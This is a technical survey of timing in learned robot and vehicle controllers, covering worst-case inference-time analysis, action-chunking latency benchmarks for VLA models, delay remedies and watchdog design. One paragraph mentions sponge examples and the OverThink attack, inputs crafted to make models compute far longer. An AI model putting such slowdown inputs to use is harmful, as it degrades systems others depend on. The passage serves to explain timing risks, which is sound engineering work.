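Guessing how the hardware works is risky. In *Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management*, Bakita and Anderson found flaws in three methods for managing GPUs in real time. The flaws arose largely because the methods' designers had incomplete information. Cautious assumptions are safer, but as *Exploiting Dependency and Parallelism* (2026) points out, they make the calculated limit on inference time more pessimistic. A limit several times longer than any real run may be correct but useless to a designer who has 150 ms available.

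**Measurement with a margin** takes the longest time seen in testing and adds a safety margin, often 20%, justified by little more than past experience. It assumes that the tests came close to the worst case. Que and colleagues ran the same fixed calculation 100,000 times in each of three runs on one board. The longest times in the three runs were 124, 133 and 169 ms. Adding 20% to the two lower figures gives limits of 149 and 160 ms, both of which the slowest run exceeded.

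**Statistical extrapolation** estimates times longer than any measured so far. A common version, from extreme value theory, picks a high threshold $u$ and fits a curve to the times above it:

$$P(X > x) = p_u\left(1 + \xi\,\frac{x-u}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

Here $p_u$ is the share of times above the threshold, $\sigma$ describes their spread and $\xi$ describes how slowly the tail decays. When $\xi$ is zero, the tail falls exponentially.

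Suppose 100 of 100,000 measured times exceed 100 ms, with $\sigma$ = 5 ms. An engineer wants the time that the controller will exceed only once in a billion cycles, or about 19 months of continuous driving at 20 cycles a second. If $\xi$ is zero, that time is 169 ms, but if $\xi$ is 0.2, it is 471 ms. A hundred late cycles are too few to distinguish reliably between these two values of $\xi$.

The method also assumes that rare delays have the same causes as the measured ones. The WeRide delays came from a lock that almost never caused delays, so measurements taken while the lock was free contain no information about them. A software update can also change the causes. In Liu and colleagues' tests, one NVIDIA driver version stopped using that lock for launches, but in a later version launches and copies shared a lock again.

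### Two tasks on one processor

Even with a reliable limit on its own running time, a program may finish late because it has to wait for others. Suppose an obstacle monitor and a small network share a processor. The monitor runs every 20 ms, needs up to 5 ms and can interrupt the network. The network runs every 50 ms, needs up to 28 ms and must finish before its next run is due. Its longest response time $R$ is the smallest solution of

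$$R = C + \left\lceil \frac{R}{T_m} \right\rceil C_m$$

where $C$ is the network's own running time, $C_m$ the monitor's, and $T_m$ the monitor's period. The brackets mean rounding up to a whole number of interruptions. $R$ is on both sides because the longer the network takes, the more often the monitor interrupts it.

The calculation starts with the network's own 28 ms. The monitor can run twice in that time, which brings the total to 38 ms. The monitor can still run only twice in 38 ms, so 38 ms is the worst case, and the network meets its deadline.

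Now suppose the monitor needs 8 ms. With two interruptions the network would finish after 44 ms, but the monitor interrupts a third time before then. The network therefore finishes after 52 ms and misses its deadline, even though the processor's load is only 96%. The monitor's extra 3 ms lengthens the network's response time by 14 ms.

The calculation assumes that the monitor can interrupt the network immediately. *RTGPU* (2025) attributes much of the unpredictability of GPUs to uninterruptible copies between CPU and GPU memory. If the network's entire 28 ms were uninterruptible, the original 5 ms monitor could finish as late as 33 ms, well after its next run was due. Waiting for a lock adds another term to the equation, which gives a bound only if that wait has a limit. With the CUDA version from the WeRide car, Liu and colleagues could make a launch wait indefinitely.

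### Inputs that make a model slow

Alpamayo-1.5, one of the models tested on the van, generates reasoning text before it plans, and the length of that text depends on the image. When the model ran alone, its median inference time was 1.3 s and its 95th percentile was 2.3 s.

An attacker can slow some models down through their inputs. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described sponge examples, inputs crafted to make a neural network use far more time and energy than usual. In 2025 *OverThink*, by Abhinav Kumar and colleagues, showed that attackers can also make reasoning models think for much longer and still give correct answers. The longest time measured with normal inputs is therefore not an upper bound for a model whose computation depends on its input, however long the test.

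### Designs with predictable timing

The most direct protection against variable inference time is a network that does the same amount of work for every input. Que and colleagues compared networks that use camera images to map the occupied space around a car. The running time of SparseOcc, whose workload depends on the scene, had a standard deviation of 27.5% of the mean, compared with 1.1% for OPUS, which always makes the same number of queries. Both save time by skipping empty space, so a network can be efficient and still have a predictable running time.

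Even when a network does the same amount of work each time, its run time can vary. Que and colleagues put a third network on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the designer can configure for one job. One step always visits the same 302,558 points, which should take 4.7 ms based on the number of clock cycles. But the chip also has to read data from memory, so the step took 52.5 ms, and up to 88.7 ms when other programs were using the memory heavily. The full network took about 1.3 s per frame, which is too slow for driving, and the team could bound only 11.6 ms of that by calculation. The runs of 100,000 frames used a smaller substitute calculation.

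An early-exit network can stop partway and still give a usable answer. Stopping once its confidence passes a threshold saves time on average, but a difficult image still takes the full time. To limit the worst case, the network has to stop after a set time or at a set layer, regardless of its confidence.

Singh, Molla and colleagues (2024), in *Co-designing Perception-based Autonomous Systems on CPU-GPU platforms*, let an object detector stop at an earlier layer to leave more time for the program that steers the car. That program plans a number of steps ahead, and planning further ahead takes longer. With $d$ as the detector's depth and $H$ as the number of steps, the two must satisfy

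$$e_{\text{detect}}(d) + e_{\text{plan}}(H) \le \tau$$

where $e$ is the running time of each and $\tau$ is the time available. In simulated driving, the deepest detector with the shortest planning horizon kept poorly to the lane. The shallowest detector with the longest horizon did well by day, but at night and in rain it missed lane markings and other objects. Combinations chosen for each scene kept closest to the lane in all three. Singh and colleagues made these choices before the drive, however, and they measured the running times without bounding them.

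Reserving hardware reduces the time spent waiting for other programs. Sinha and colleagues at NVIDIA keep the whole loop on the GPU, so the CPU launches nothing after the start. While other programs loaded the CPU, the gap between the fastest and slowest runs of each of five networks was 9 to 86 µs, compared with at least 1 ms and as much as 98 ms when the CPU launched the networks. The longest delay from camera to display fell from 18.8 to 13.4 ms. The design needs a fixed sequence of calculations and a locked clock speed, and programs on the same GPU can still delay one another through shared caches and memory. Bakita and Anderson built a tool, nvtaskset, that assigns parts of a GPU to separate tasks, and they report that it enforces the division better than NVIDIA's own features.

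Swami (*When Correct Outputs Aren't Enough*, 2026) ran the same image classifier on the GPU and the CPU of a small NVIDIA board. Under heavy load from other programs, the GPU version still took about 10.6 ms, while the CPU version's average time rose from 14.5 to 104 ms. The predictions barely changed. The underlying paper, *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026), reports no slowdown with four other networks on the same GPU. These results probably don't apply to larger systems. In Que and colleagues' tests, a second workload pushed a powerful GPU's slowest run to more than twice its median, and on the van, CPU load alone slowed models that ran on the GPU.

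### Plasma control at 10 kHz

A neural network can meet a much stricter time limit than a car's if its designers build it for that limit. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Jonas Degrave, Federico Felici and colleagues at DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center described a network they had trained in simulation to control all 19 magnetic control coils of the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion research. The network had to issue new commands in every 100 µs cycle. A delay as long as WeRide's longest launch delay would have lasted 21 cycles.

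The team met the limit by using two networks in training. A large one judged the actions and could be slow because it never ran on the real machine. The network that controlled the plasma was small and did the same calculations in every cycle. The team compiled it into a program that relied on as little other software as possible and left out unnecessary calculations. On the real tokamak, it held the plasma in several shapes and kept two separate plasmas in the chamber at once. An experiment on TCV lasts only a few seconds, or tens of thousands of cycles, so the results show that the controller kept up but not how rare a late command would be.

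In 2023 Brendan Tracey and colleagues at DeepMind reported that they had improved shape accuracy by up to 65% in simulation and cut training time to a third or less. They also tested the improved controllers on the TCV tokamak. In 2025 DeepMind announced that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on controlling SPARC, a larger tokamak under construction in Massachusetts.

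## Getting good actions from a learned policy that answers late

The network that controlled the plasma in Lausanne was small enough to compute new commands every control cycle. VLA models often have billions of parameters, and computing one answer usually takes several cycles even on a powerful GPU. The robot therefore must act on plans that are already out of date. How much this matters depends on the task, the surroundings and what the robot does while it waits.

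### How a VLA model moves a robot

A VLA model is a policy, which in robotics means a rule that turns observations into actions. Its first part encodes the camera images and the written instruction, and its second part generates the action chunk. In π0.5 and SmolVLA, the second part starts with random numbers and refines them into a sequence of movements in ten steps. *Same Path, Less Time* reports that each step takes about 5% of π0.5's inference time and 8.5% of SmolVLA's.

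With chunks, a robot can receive 20 commands a second from a model that runs only three or four times a second. In the simplest approach, the robot executes part of a chunk, stops, takes a new image and holds its position until the next chunk is ready. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) points out that these pauses slow the robot and change how it moves, which can take it into situations absent from its training data.

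Alternatively, the arm can carry out the rest of the old chunk while the model computes the next one. *SmolVLA* (2025) compared this approach with pausing in tests on real robots. Success rates were similar on three tasks, but in a fixed time the robot that kept moving picked and placed 19 cubes, while the one that paused managed 9.

A robot that keeps moving has to skip the start of each new chunk. If two actions' worth of time has passed since the camera took the image, the robot should begin with the third action. When *Same Path, Less Time* left out this correction in a simulated test at 1.5 times normal speed, the arm repeated movements it had already made, and its success rate fell from 93.5% to 71%.

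### How old the observations become

*VLALagBench* gives formulas for average staleness. Let $H$ be the number of actions the robot executes from each chunk and $L$ the inference latency, counted in control cycles. The average staleness, also in cycles, is

$$\text{pausing: } \frac{H-1}{2}+L \qquad\qquad \text{continuous inference: } \frac{3L-1}{2}$$

Suppose the robot executes five actions of 50 ms each and inference takes 100 ms, so $H$ = 5 and $L$ = 2. If the robot pauses during inference, its image is 100 ms old when the first action starts and 300 ms old when the fifth starts, an average of 200 ms. With continuous inference, the robot keeps moving and each inference call starts as soon as the previous one ends. The robot skips the first two actions of a chunk, starts the next two when the image is 100 and 150 ms old, an average of 125 ms, and then switches to a newer chunk.

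A third option is to keep moving but call the model only once for every five actions. The table compares all three, leaving out camera and motor delays:

| Mode | Average staleness | Movement of an object at 0.1 m/s | Inference calls per second | Longest time to respond to a sudden event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | 200 ms | 2 cm | 2.9 | 450 ms |
| Moving, one call per five actions | 200 ms | 2 cm | 4 | 350 ms |
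| Moving, continuous inference | 125 ms | 1.25 cm | 10 | 200 ms |

The last column matters most if a person reaches into the workspace. If the hand appears just after the camera takes an image, the model cannot respond until it has processed the next image. The arm in the first example had to begin stopping within 150 ms, and none of the three modes could guarantee that.

Continuous inference loses its advantage as latency grows. At 250 ms of latency, all three modes have an average staleness of 350 ms. Continuous inference also needs many more calls, which is a problem if several robots share a server.

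Chunks can also hide a stall for a while. π0.5 can produce a chunk of 50 actions, which lasts 2.5 s at 20 commands a second. If the model hangs, the arm could keep moving until its last image is 2.5 s old.

### How much success a delay costs

*VLALagBench*, published in November 2026, measures these effects on four tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks for robot arms. The arm has to drop a package into a basket, set a bowl on a plate, pick a bowl up from a cabinet or open a drawer. In each task the target moves along a closed path at up to 0.2 m/s. The benchmark tests π0.5 and two other VLA models, GR00T N1.7 and MolmoAct2, in versions that succeed about 97% of the time when nothing moves. It runs 200 episodes in each setting, with latencies from 0 to 250 ms, and extends the time limit to make up for pauses.

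When π0.5 paused for each inference, a latency of 100 ms cut its success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% at setting a bowl on a plate moving at 0.1 m/s. Its success rate at picking up a bowl moving at the same speed fell less, from 86.5% to 74.0%. When the targets were almost stationary, even 200 ms changed success by only a few percentage points, so benchmarks with stationary objects barely show the effect of latency.

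The tasks differ partly in the precision they need. The bowl has to land within 3 cm of the plate's centre, and the plate moves 2 cm during an extra 200 ms of staleness. The basket's opening is 12.2 cm wide, so stale images matter less, but pauses matter more. With 200 ms of latency, pauses cut the arm's average speed by 34% as it approached the basket, and the arm fell behind. The models had learned from demonstrations with stationary objects, and they moved the arm at about the same speed however fast the target moved.

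The designers found that latency affects success much as a faster target would. Their formula multiplies the target's speed by

$$\lambda = 1 + a\,\frac{\bar{s}-\bar{s}_0}{\bar{s}_0} + b\,\frac{I}{H}$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average staleness, $\bar{s}_0$ the average staleness without latency, and $I$ the number of cycles the robot waits for each chunk. The constants $a$ and $b$ describe how sensitive the task is to stale images and to pauses. For setting down the bowl with π0.5, they are 0.33 and 0.32. In the example with 100 ms of latency, average staleness doubles from 100 to 200 ms and the robot waits two cycles for every five actions, so $\lambda$ is about 1.46. A plate moving at 0.1 m/s is then as difficult as one moving at 0.146 m/s would be for a model with no latency. For the drawer, $a$ is close to zero and $b$ is 1.41, so almost all the harm comes from pauses.

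For π0.5, the formula predicted success rates at latencies left out of the fit with a typical error of 5.7 percentage points. It fit GR00T N1.7 poorly, partly because that model often failed when objects merely started in unfamiliar places.

Keeping the arm moving helped most where pauses had caused the failures. With 200 ms of latency and the basket moving at 0.1 m/s, it raised π0.5's success from 48.5% to 81.5%, but GR00T N1.7's only from 30% to 32%. It did not reliably restore success at setting down or picking up the bowl. With 250 ms of latency and an almost stationary basket, π0.5 succeeded 76% of the time when the arm kept moving, compared with 91% when it paused. When it kept moving at that latency, the arm executed the sixth to tenth actions of each chunk instead of the first five.

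The location of the computer can matter more than its speed. With the plate moving at 0.075 m/s, π0.5 succeeded in 95% of episodes at the latency expected from a consumer GPU on a local wireless network, about 38 ms. It succeeded in 41.5% at the latency expected from a faster GPU in a distant data centre, 218 ms. The GPU running times were measured, but the network delays came from published estimates.

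They also tested MolmoAct2 on a real arm, with five attempts per setting. It never failed with stationary objects. With a small bag moving at 0.02 m/s, successful pick-ups fell from three of five to none as latency rose from 267 to 467 ms. Five attempts are too few for a reliable rate, but the decline matches the simulations. The benchmark counts completed tasks, however, and a failed attempt is not necessarily dangerous.

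### Delay combined with an unfamiliar view

In *When Delay Meets Drift*, Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) counted dangerous movements directly. In their simulations, also from November 2026, π0.5 had to pick up a black bowl and put it on a plate in ten LIBERO scenes. They turned the main camera around the workspace by 0, 30, 45 or 60° and delayed the model's actions by 0, 50, 100, 200 or 400 ms. The simulator stops while the model computes, so they had to add the delays themselves, and the arm continued on its old chunk during each delay. Each of the 20 combinations used the same 200 starting situations and the same random numbers, making 4,000 episodes.

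An episode counted as a safety violation if the robot moved an uninvolved object by more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object, a fixture or the table with more than 150 newtons. The extreme combinations gave these results:

| Camera shift | Delay | Task success | Safety violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 97.0% | 4.5% |
| None | 400 ms | 91.5% | 8.0% |
| 60° | None | 57.5% | 21.5% |
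| 60° | 400 ms | 6.0% | 58.5% |

The delay added 3.5 percentage points of violations under the normal view and 37 under the shifted one. Liu and Thapa Magar measure the difference with an interaction term:

$$I = R_{\text{both}} - R_{\text{shift}} - R_{\text{delay}} + R_{\text{neither}}$$

Here $R$ is the violation rate with both disturbances, with the camera shift alone, with the delay alone or with neither. If the two effects added up, $I$ would be zero. For a 60° camera shift and a 400 ms delay, $I$ was 58.5 − 21.5 − 8.0 + 4.5 = 33.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 25 to 43. It was positive in all ten scenes. At a delay of 200 ms, slightly less time than π0.5 needs to compute one chunk on the consumer GPU they used, $I$ was 16.5 points.

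The delay multiplied the violation rate by 1.8 under the normal view and by 2.7 under the shifted one. Because the rate under the shifted view was already higher, multiplying both rates by the same factor would also have produced a larger increase there, but the higher starting rate does not explain the whole difference.

Liu and Thapa Magar explain the result by exhausted margins. Suppose the arm would normally pass 3 cm from another bowl. If the camera shift sends it 2 cm off course, it still misses the bowl, and the same is true if only the delay does so. Together they send it 4 cm off course and it hits the bowl. More generally, let $F(x)$ be the share of episodes with a margin of at most $x$, and let $u_{\text{shift}}$ and $u_{\text{delay}}$ be the amounts that the two disturbances use up. Then

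$$I = \left[F(u_{\text{shift}}+u_{\text{delay}}) - F(u_{\text{delay}})\right] - \left[F(u_{\text{shift}}) - F(0)\right]$$

This is positive when $F$ gets steeper as the error grows, so that each extra centimetre uses up the margin in more episodes than the one before. The explanation fits the data, but the experiment did not measure the margins. The explanation also may not hold when most episodes are already unsafe, because few episodes then have any margin left.

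Unstable plans may contribute too. Disagreement between successive chunks was about twice as large at 60° as at the normal view. But among episodes with the same view, disagreement measured without delay did not predict how much harm the delay would do, so a monitor could not rely on disagreement alone as a warning.

The delay also made failures more dangerous, raising the share of failed episodes with a violation from 44% to 62% at 60°. Liu and Thapa Magar had expected more cases in which the robot completed the task but did something unsafe on the way, but these made up at most 5% of episodes in every combination.

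The researchers call their evidence preliminary because it covers one policy, one set of tasks and one pair of disturbances, with simulated delays. The delay was also constant within each episode, so the results do not cover jitter or long stalls. Even so, they show why a team should test how a robot handles latency and unfamiliar scenes together, not just separately.

### Making successive chunks agree

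Switching between chunks can itself be dangerous. Black and colleagues give the example of an arm whose old chunk would take it above an obstacle and whose new chunk would take it below. If the arm switches halfway, it jerks from one path towards the other. Averaging the two paths makes the movement smoother but may send the arm into the obstacle.

Their method, real-time chunking, makes the new chunk continue the old one. It predicts the delay from recent delays and fixes the actions that the robot will execute in the meantime. The model then fills in the rest of the chunk, much as an image model fills in a missing part of a picture. Each refinement step becomes

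$$A^{\tau+1/n} = A^{\tau} + \frac{1}{n}\,(v + g)$$

where $A^{\tau}$ is the partly refined chunk, $n$ the number of steps, $v$ the change that the model would make on its own and $g$ a correction towards the old chunk. In an example with a delay of four cycles, the correction has full weight for the first four actions, decreasing weight for the next seven and none for the last five. The later actions can therefore respond to the new image.

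Real-time chunking works with existing models without retraining. It kept the movements of real two-armed robots smooth and let them light a match with delays of over 300 ms. But *Same Path, Less Time* found that computing the correction made inference take 1.79 times as long for π0.5, which increased the delay from three cycles to six. In the paper's simulations with stationary objects, real-time chunking succeeded in 91.7% of episodes, compared with 95.0% when the robot simply switched chunks at the right action. The paper was promoting a competing method and used its own implementation, so the measured slowdown is stronger evidence than the comparison of success rates.

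Even with smoother movement, the robot is still acting on an old image. With a delay of six 50 ms cycles, it is committed to 300 ms of movement before the new chunk can change anything. The correction also pulls the next actions towards the old plan, which may be a disadvantage if something has just moved into the way.

*Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (2025) avoids the extra computation by simulating delay during training. For each example, the training program picks a delay, gives the model the actions the robot would execute during that delay, and trains it to produce the rest. In simulated tasks with fast motion, this method did better than the original at delays of two cycles or more, and the gap grew with the delay. At delays of zero or one cycle, it did very slightly worse. The method requires a round of fine-tuning, so a team needs access to the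 model's weights to use it.

Training on a range of delays is especially useful if latency varies during operation. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* compared four remedies at delays of up to 20 cycles and found this method the most robust of those that need training. It also worked at delays outside its training range. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Prior Denoising for Smooth Real-Time Chunking*, loosened the link to the old chunk so that later actions are only partly constrained. One version solved 80.9% of simulated tasks, compared with 81.5% for the stricter method, and another reduced jerkiness at high delays by almost 10%.

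### Predicting the robot's own position

The model has no image of how the scene will look when its new actions begin, but the robot's own position by then is easier to predict. *VLASH* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) predicts it from the actions left in the old chunk. If the gripper is at 10 cm and has two movements of 1 cm left, it should be at 12 cm when the new chunk starts. The model receives the current image and this predicted position, and plans from that position.

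Giving an existing model the predicted position was not enough, because the models Tang and colleagues tested relied mostly on the image. The team therefore fine-tuned the models on examples in which the same image appears with several later positions of the robot, each paired with the correct actions from that position. A model that ignores the position cannot fit these examples. Predicting the position requires only addition, so the method does not slow inference.

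With this method, π0.5 could play table-tennis rallies against a person. Tang and colleagues report reactions up to 11.8 times faster than when the robot pauses, and up to 30.5% better accuracy in simulation than when it keeps moving without a correction. The robot reacted faster because it looked at the scene more often, although the model itself ran no faster.

The method does not predict how other people or objects will move. A hand moving at 1 m/s travels 10 cm during a 100 ms delay, but the model still acts on its old position. The arm's predicted position may also be wrong if resistance keeps the arm from completing its commands. In the comparison of four remedies, VLASH traded off performance at short delays against performance at long ones.

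Liu and Thapa Magar expect remedies such as real-time chunking and VLASH to reduce the interaction between delay and camera shift but not remove it, since both disturbances would still use up some of the margin. They have not tested this.

### Learning to correct late actions

The remedies so far either train a model to imitate demonstrations or use an existing model unchanged. In reinforcement learning, a robot instead tries actions and learns from a reward. The standard mathematics assumes that each action depends on the current state, but a slow model's actions depend on an earlier one. Training that ignores this delay can attribute a success or failure to the wrong action.

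In *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) add a small, fast network to a large vision-language-action (VLA) model. While the robot executes its current chunk of actions, the VLA model prepares several candidates for the next one. When they are ready, the small network adjusts each candidate using the newest camera image. A third network estimates how likely each original and adjusted version is to lead to success, and the robot executes the one with the highest estimate.

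The team tested this on a real robot that balanced a ball, picked a block off a rotating plate, took an object from another moving arm and kicked a ball past a moving defender. Latency was about 67 ms for picking and 167 ms for the other tasks, 100 ms of which the team had added. After at most ten minutes of practice data per task, the average success rate was 97%, compared with 42% for the model fine-tuned only on demonstrations.

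Other tests separate the causes of this improvement. Combining the fine-tuned model with the training-time version of real-time chunking raised success from 42% to 60%. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 83%, and correcting actions with the newest image added the remaining 14 points. Each figure comes from 30 attempts per task.

People had to reset the scene between attempts, and the team had to write a separate success detector for each task. Training rewarded completing the task, so a robot trained this way learns to avoid a collision only if it makes the task fail. The small network can change each action only within a fixed limit. This keeps the robot close to behaviour the large model has learned, but it may prevent a large correction such as an emergency stop.

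*TIC-VLA* (2026) applies a related idea to robots that move among people and obstacles. A fast policy receives the slow model's late output, along with how old that output is and how far the robot has moved since. The fast policy learns first from demonstrations with random delays, then by reinforcement learning with the same kind of delay.

### Using a cheaper model or a coarser image

Before accepting a model's delay, engineers can often reduce it. *BLURR* (Ma, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) cut the time per control step of a controller built on π0, a predecessor of π0.5, from 162 to 17 ms on a powerful GPU without retraining. Lower numerical precision and compiled code brought the time down to 57 ms. The rest of the reduction came from processing the written instruction only once, using faster attention code and cutting the number of refinement steps from ten to one.

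Average success on four simulated tasks was almost unchanged, at 71% compared with 70%. Success at stacking blocks fell from 53% to 46%, but with 100 episodes per controller, that difference could be chance. The faster controller's actions were about as good overall, but the tasks had no moving targets, so the results don't show how much a robot gains by reacting sooner.

Cutting the refinement to one step is risky because, in theory, it produces the average of the model's likely plans. If the model would go left of an obstacle half the time and right the other half, the average goes straight into it. *Same Path, Less Time* describes this risk but reports no loss of success in its tests. For SmolVLA, one-step refinement cut the delay from five cycles to one and raised success from 60% to 79% at normal speed. In practice, the single step did not produce exactly the average, and a test with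 few choices between very different paths might not reveal the problem.

Using a coarser image is the other simple option, and its effect depends on what the robot must see. The driving network that Weng and Yun tested missed more red lights with a coarser image, but using full resolution everywhere raised its delay to 150 ms, and the car had a collision in seven of 12 runs. It had no collisions when it used the coarser image on the open road, with a delay of 100 ms, and switched to full resolution at 150 ms only near traffic lights. The two setups had similar numbers of red-light violations, at 18 and 17 respectively.

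### When longer computation pays

A slower model is worth using if the improvement in its actions is larger than the error added by the wait. Suppose a larger model places a bowl 0.5 cm more accurately but takes 100 ms longer. If the plate moves at 0.1 m/s and the model does not predict its movement, the plate travels an extra 1 cm and the larger model does worse. The two models break even at a speed of

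$$v^* = \frac{\Delta e}{\Delta L}$$

where $\Delta e$ is the gain in accuracy and $\Delta L$ the extra latency. In the example this is 5 cm/s, and below that speed the larger model is better. The formula doesn't cover mistakes about what to do. A quick action towards the wrong object has no value, so a robot that has misunderstood its instruction may need to think longer even if the scene is changing.

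Longer reasoning often doesn't improve a robot's plan. *DIRECT* (2026) compared a language model that reasons at length before planning a robot's steps with a version that answers directly. In 44% of cases the direct version did at least as well, with less than 2% of the latency. In the rest, reasoning improved the plan. *ELASTIC* (2026) learns how much computation to use in each situation, varying the number of refinement steps and candidate actions. In simulated tasks it balanced success and computation better than fixed settings did.

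Another approach is to let a slow model reason while a faster policy controls the robot's movement. In *RoboThink* (2026), a language model guided a robot policy and solved 53% of tasks within a minute, while language models controlling the robot on their own solved at most 1%. The robot still waited 8.2 s for each call to the language model, so this approach suits decisions that can wait.

There is little evidence on how longer computation affects safety. Liu and Thapa Magar's experiment made the robot wait without giving the model any extra computation, so it measured only the harm from the delay. They propose running larger models and longer refinement in real time, with hazards at different distances, to find where the risk is lowest.

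Slowing the machine down can make longer computation times tolerable. At half speed, an arm moves half as far during the same delay, and a car needs only a quarter of the braking distance. But slowing the machine doesn't slow the people and vehicles around it, so a robot must still compute its response to an approaching forklift before the forklift arrives.

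## Detecting a stalled controller with watchdogs and timeouts

Real-time chunking and the other methods for tolerating delay help when the model's output is late. If the model hangs and produces no output, something outside it, usually a watchdog, has to detect the stall. In the braking example, it has only 250 ms to do so.

### How a watchdog works

A watchdog is a timer that counts down to zero unless the program it monitors resets it. For example, a control loop that runs every 50 ms could reset a 100 ms watchdog at the end of each cycle. If the loop hangs, the timer runs out and the watchdog restarts the computer, cuts the power to the motors or switches to a fallback controller. Some watchdogs act in two stages, first putting the outputs into a safe state and then restarting the computer.

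Ganssle's *Great Watchdog Timers For Embedded Systems* describes a failure on the Clementine spacecraft, which was flying without an active watchdog. In May 1994, after two months of mapping the Moon, its computer apparently locked up with one or more thrusters firing. The designers had put a time limit on thruster firing, but the limit was part of the software and stopped working when the software hung. Controllers on Earth sent software resets for 20 minutes without effect. A hardware reset brought the computer back, but by then the fuel was almost gone, and the planned flight to an asteroid was impossible. The processor had a built-in watchdog that the team had not used, over the objections of the lead software designer. The team later regretted this, though it also noted that a simple watchdog might have missed this failure.

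Ganssle recommends a watchdog on a separate chip with its own clock, because if the watchdog shared the program's clock, a clock failure would stop both. The program should also be unable to change the watchdog's settings, since a crashed program often keeps executing instructions from the wrong place. Ganssle once saw this happen with a gauge that measured hot steel using gamma rays. The program crashed and the watchdog closed a lead shutter over the radiation source. An executive then put his head in the path of the beam, and the crashed program, which was still executing instructions, caused the watchdog to open the shutter again.

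### Windows, questions and checkpoints

A crashed program can keep resetting a simple watchdog by accident, for instance if it is stuck in a short loop that contains the reset instruction. A windowed watchdog catches this because it also triggers when a reset comes too early. One chip that Ganssle describes can accept resets only in the last quarter of the timeout period. On a robot, a windowed watchdog would also catch a control loop that finishes in 2 ms instead of 50 ms because it skipped inference.

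Correctly timed pulses don't prove that the processor can still compute, because a free-running hardware timer could send them while the processor does nothing useful. Texas Instruments' *TPS6593-Q1* (2020), the datasheet for a car chip, describes a watchdog that sends the processor a question. The processor must do a fixed series of calculations to produce a 32-bit answer, then return it as four bytes in the right order and within the right time window. The watchdog in Texas Instruments' *TPS389C03-Q1* (2022) sends three questions in one window and a fourth in the next, and counts wrong answers as violations.

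A small routine could answer all these questions correctly while the main program hangs. Programmers prevent this by making the reply depend on the main program completing its steps in order. Ganssle's method uses a variable that changes at each checkpoint. In a simplified example with single digits, the variable is 5 at the start of the loop. The first checkpoint adds 1 and checks that the result is 6, and the second adds 2 and checks that the result is 8. The program resets the watchdog and sets the variable to zero only after both checks pass. If the program jumps straight to the second checkpoint, the result is 7, so the check fails and the watchdog times out.

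AUTOSAR's *Specification of Watchdog Manager* (2021), part of a software standard developed by carmakers and their suppliers, includes three kinds of supervision. Alive supervision checks that a program reaches a checkpoint often enough but not too often. Deadline supervision checks the time between two checkpoints, and logical supervision checks their order. For a driving model, the checkpoints might be the arrival of an image, the end of inference and the sending of a command. If the model hung during inference, alive supervision would detect that the program had stopped reaching the later checkpoints, even if the rest of the software kept running. Deadline supervision catches an inference that finishes late, but it could miss a hang because it compares the times only once the program reaches the second checkpoint.

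### Heartbeats and command-loss timers

A heartbeat is a message that a component sends regularly to show another that it is still running. Heartbeats are useful where silence is otherwise normal. For example, a line that carries only emergency-stop commands is silent both when there is no emergency and when the cable has broken. If the sender transmits a heartbeat every 100 ms, the receiver can tell the difference. Ganssle suggests that the processors in a system exchange heartbeats and restart any processor that stops sending them.

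A spacecraft's command-loss timer restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If no command arrives for a set time, often days, the software treats the receiver as failed and tries to restore contact, for example by switching to backup hardware. The timer detects lost communication with Earth, unlike a watchdog, which detects a fault in the computer itself.

A robot controlled from a server may need three kinds of checks. An onboard watchdog can detect a hung motor-control program, and heartbeats from the server show that the server and the network are working. But the server's heartbeat program can keep running normally while the model hangs, so the robot also needs a timer that restarts only when a new action chunk arrives.

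### Choosing the timeout

A vehicle controller that runs 20 cycles a second completes 72,000 an hour. If a healthy controller exceeds the time limit once in a million cycles, it gives a false alarm about every 14 hours. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles with this controller would have one about every 50 seconds. Each false alarm could cause a needless stop, possibly in traffic.

A longer limit gives fewer false alarms, but how much longer it needs to be depends on the tail of the distribution. In the earlier example of statistical extrapolation, one cycle in 1,000 took more than 100 ms, and the measurements could not distinguish a tail that falls exponentially from a heavier one. The same formula gives these limits:

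| Average time between false alarms | Limit with an exponential tail | Limit with a heavier tail ($\xi$ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 hours | 135 ms | 175 ms |
| 19 months | 169 ms | 471 ms |

Making false alarms a thousand times rarer lengthens the limit by only 35 ms with the exponential tail, but by almost 300 ms with the heavier tail, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4 m. The braking example allows 400 ms in total, with 150 ms for inference and 250 ms to notice a stall. The limit of 169 ms fits easily within that total, but 471 ms doesn't. With a limit of 400 ms and the heavier tail, the car would have a false alarm about every seven months of continuous driving.

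Designers can also set the watchdog to raise an alarm only after two late cycles in a row. If one cycle in 1,000 is late and the delays are independent, two in a row happen about once in a million cycles, and the second check adds only 50 ms. But delays often come in clusters, as they did in WeRide's test car, so two late cycles in a row are more common than that.

When heartbeats travel over a network, the timeout has to allow for variation in their delay. Suppose a controller sends a heartbeat every 100 ms and each takes between 0 and 50 ms to arrive. Two heartbeats from a healthy controller can then arrive 150 ms apart, so a shorter timeout would cause false alarms. But if the controller crashes just after sending a heartbeat that takes 50 ms to arrive, a 150 ms timeout detects the crash only after 200 ms. That uses up most of the time available for noticing a stall, even with a strict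 limit on network delay.

### Why a slow controller looks like a dead one

Without an upper limit on a controller's response time, no timeout can reliably distinguish a slow controller from a dead one. Suppose a monitor declares a controller dead after 400 ms of silence. The controller may have crashed, or it may still be working and due to answer at 401 ms. The monitor receives nothing during the 400 ms in either case, so it declares the controller dead in both. A one-second timeout would fail in the same way if the answer arrived just after one second. If the monitor waited forever, it would never mistake a slow controller for a dead one, but it would never detect a crash either.

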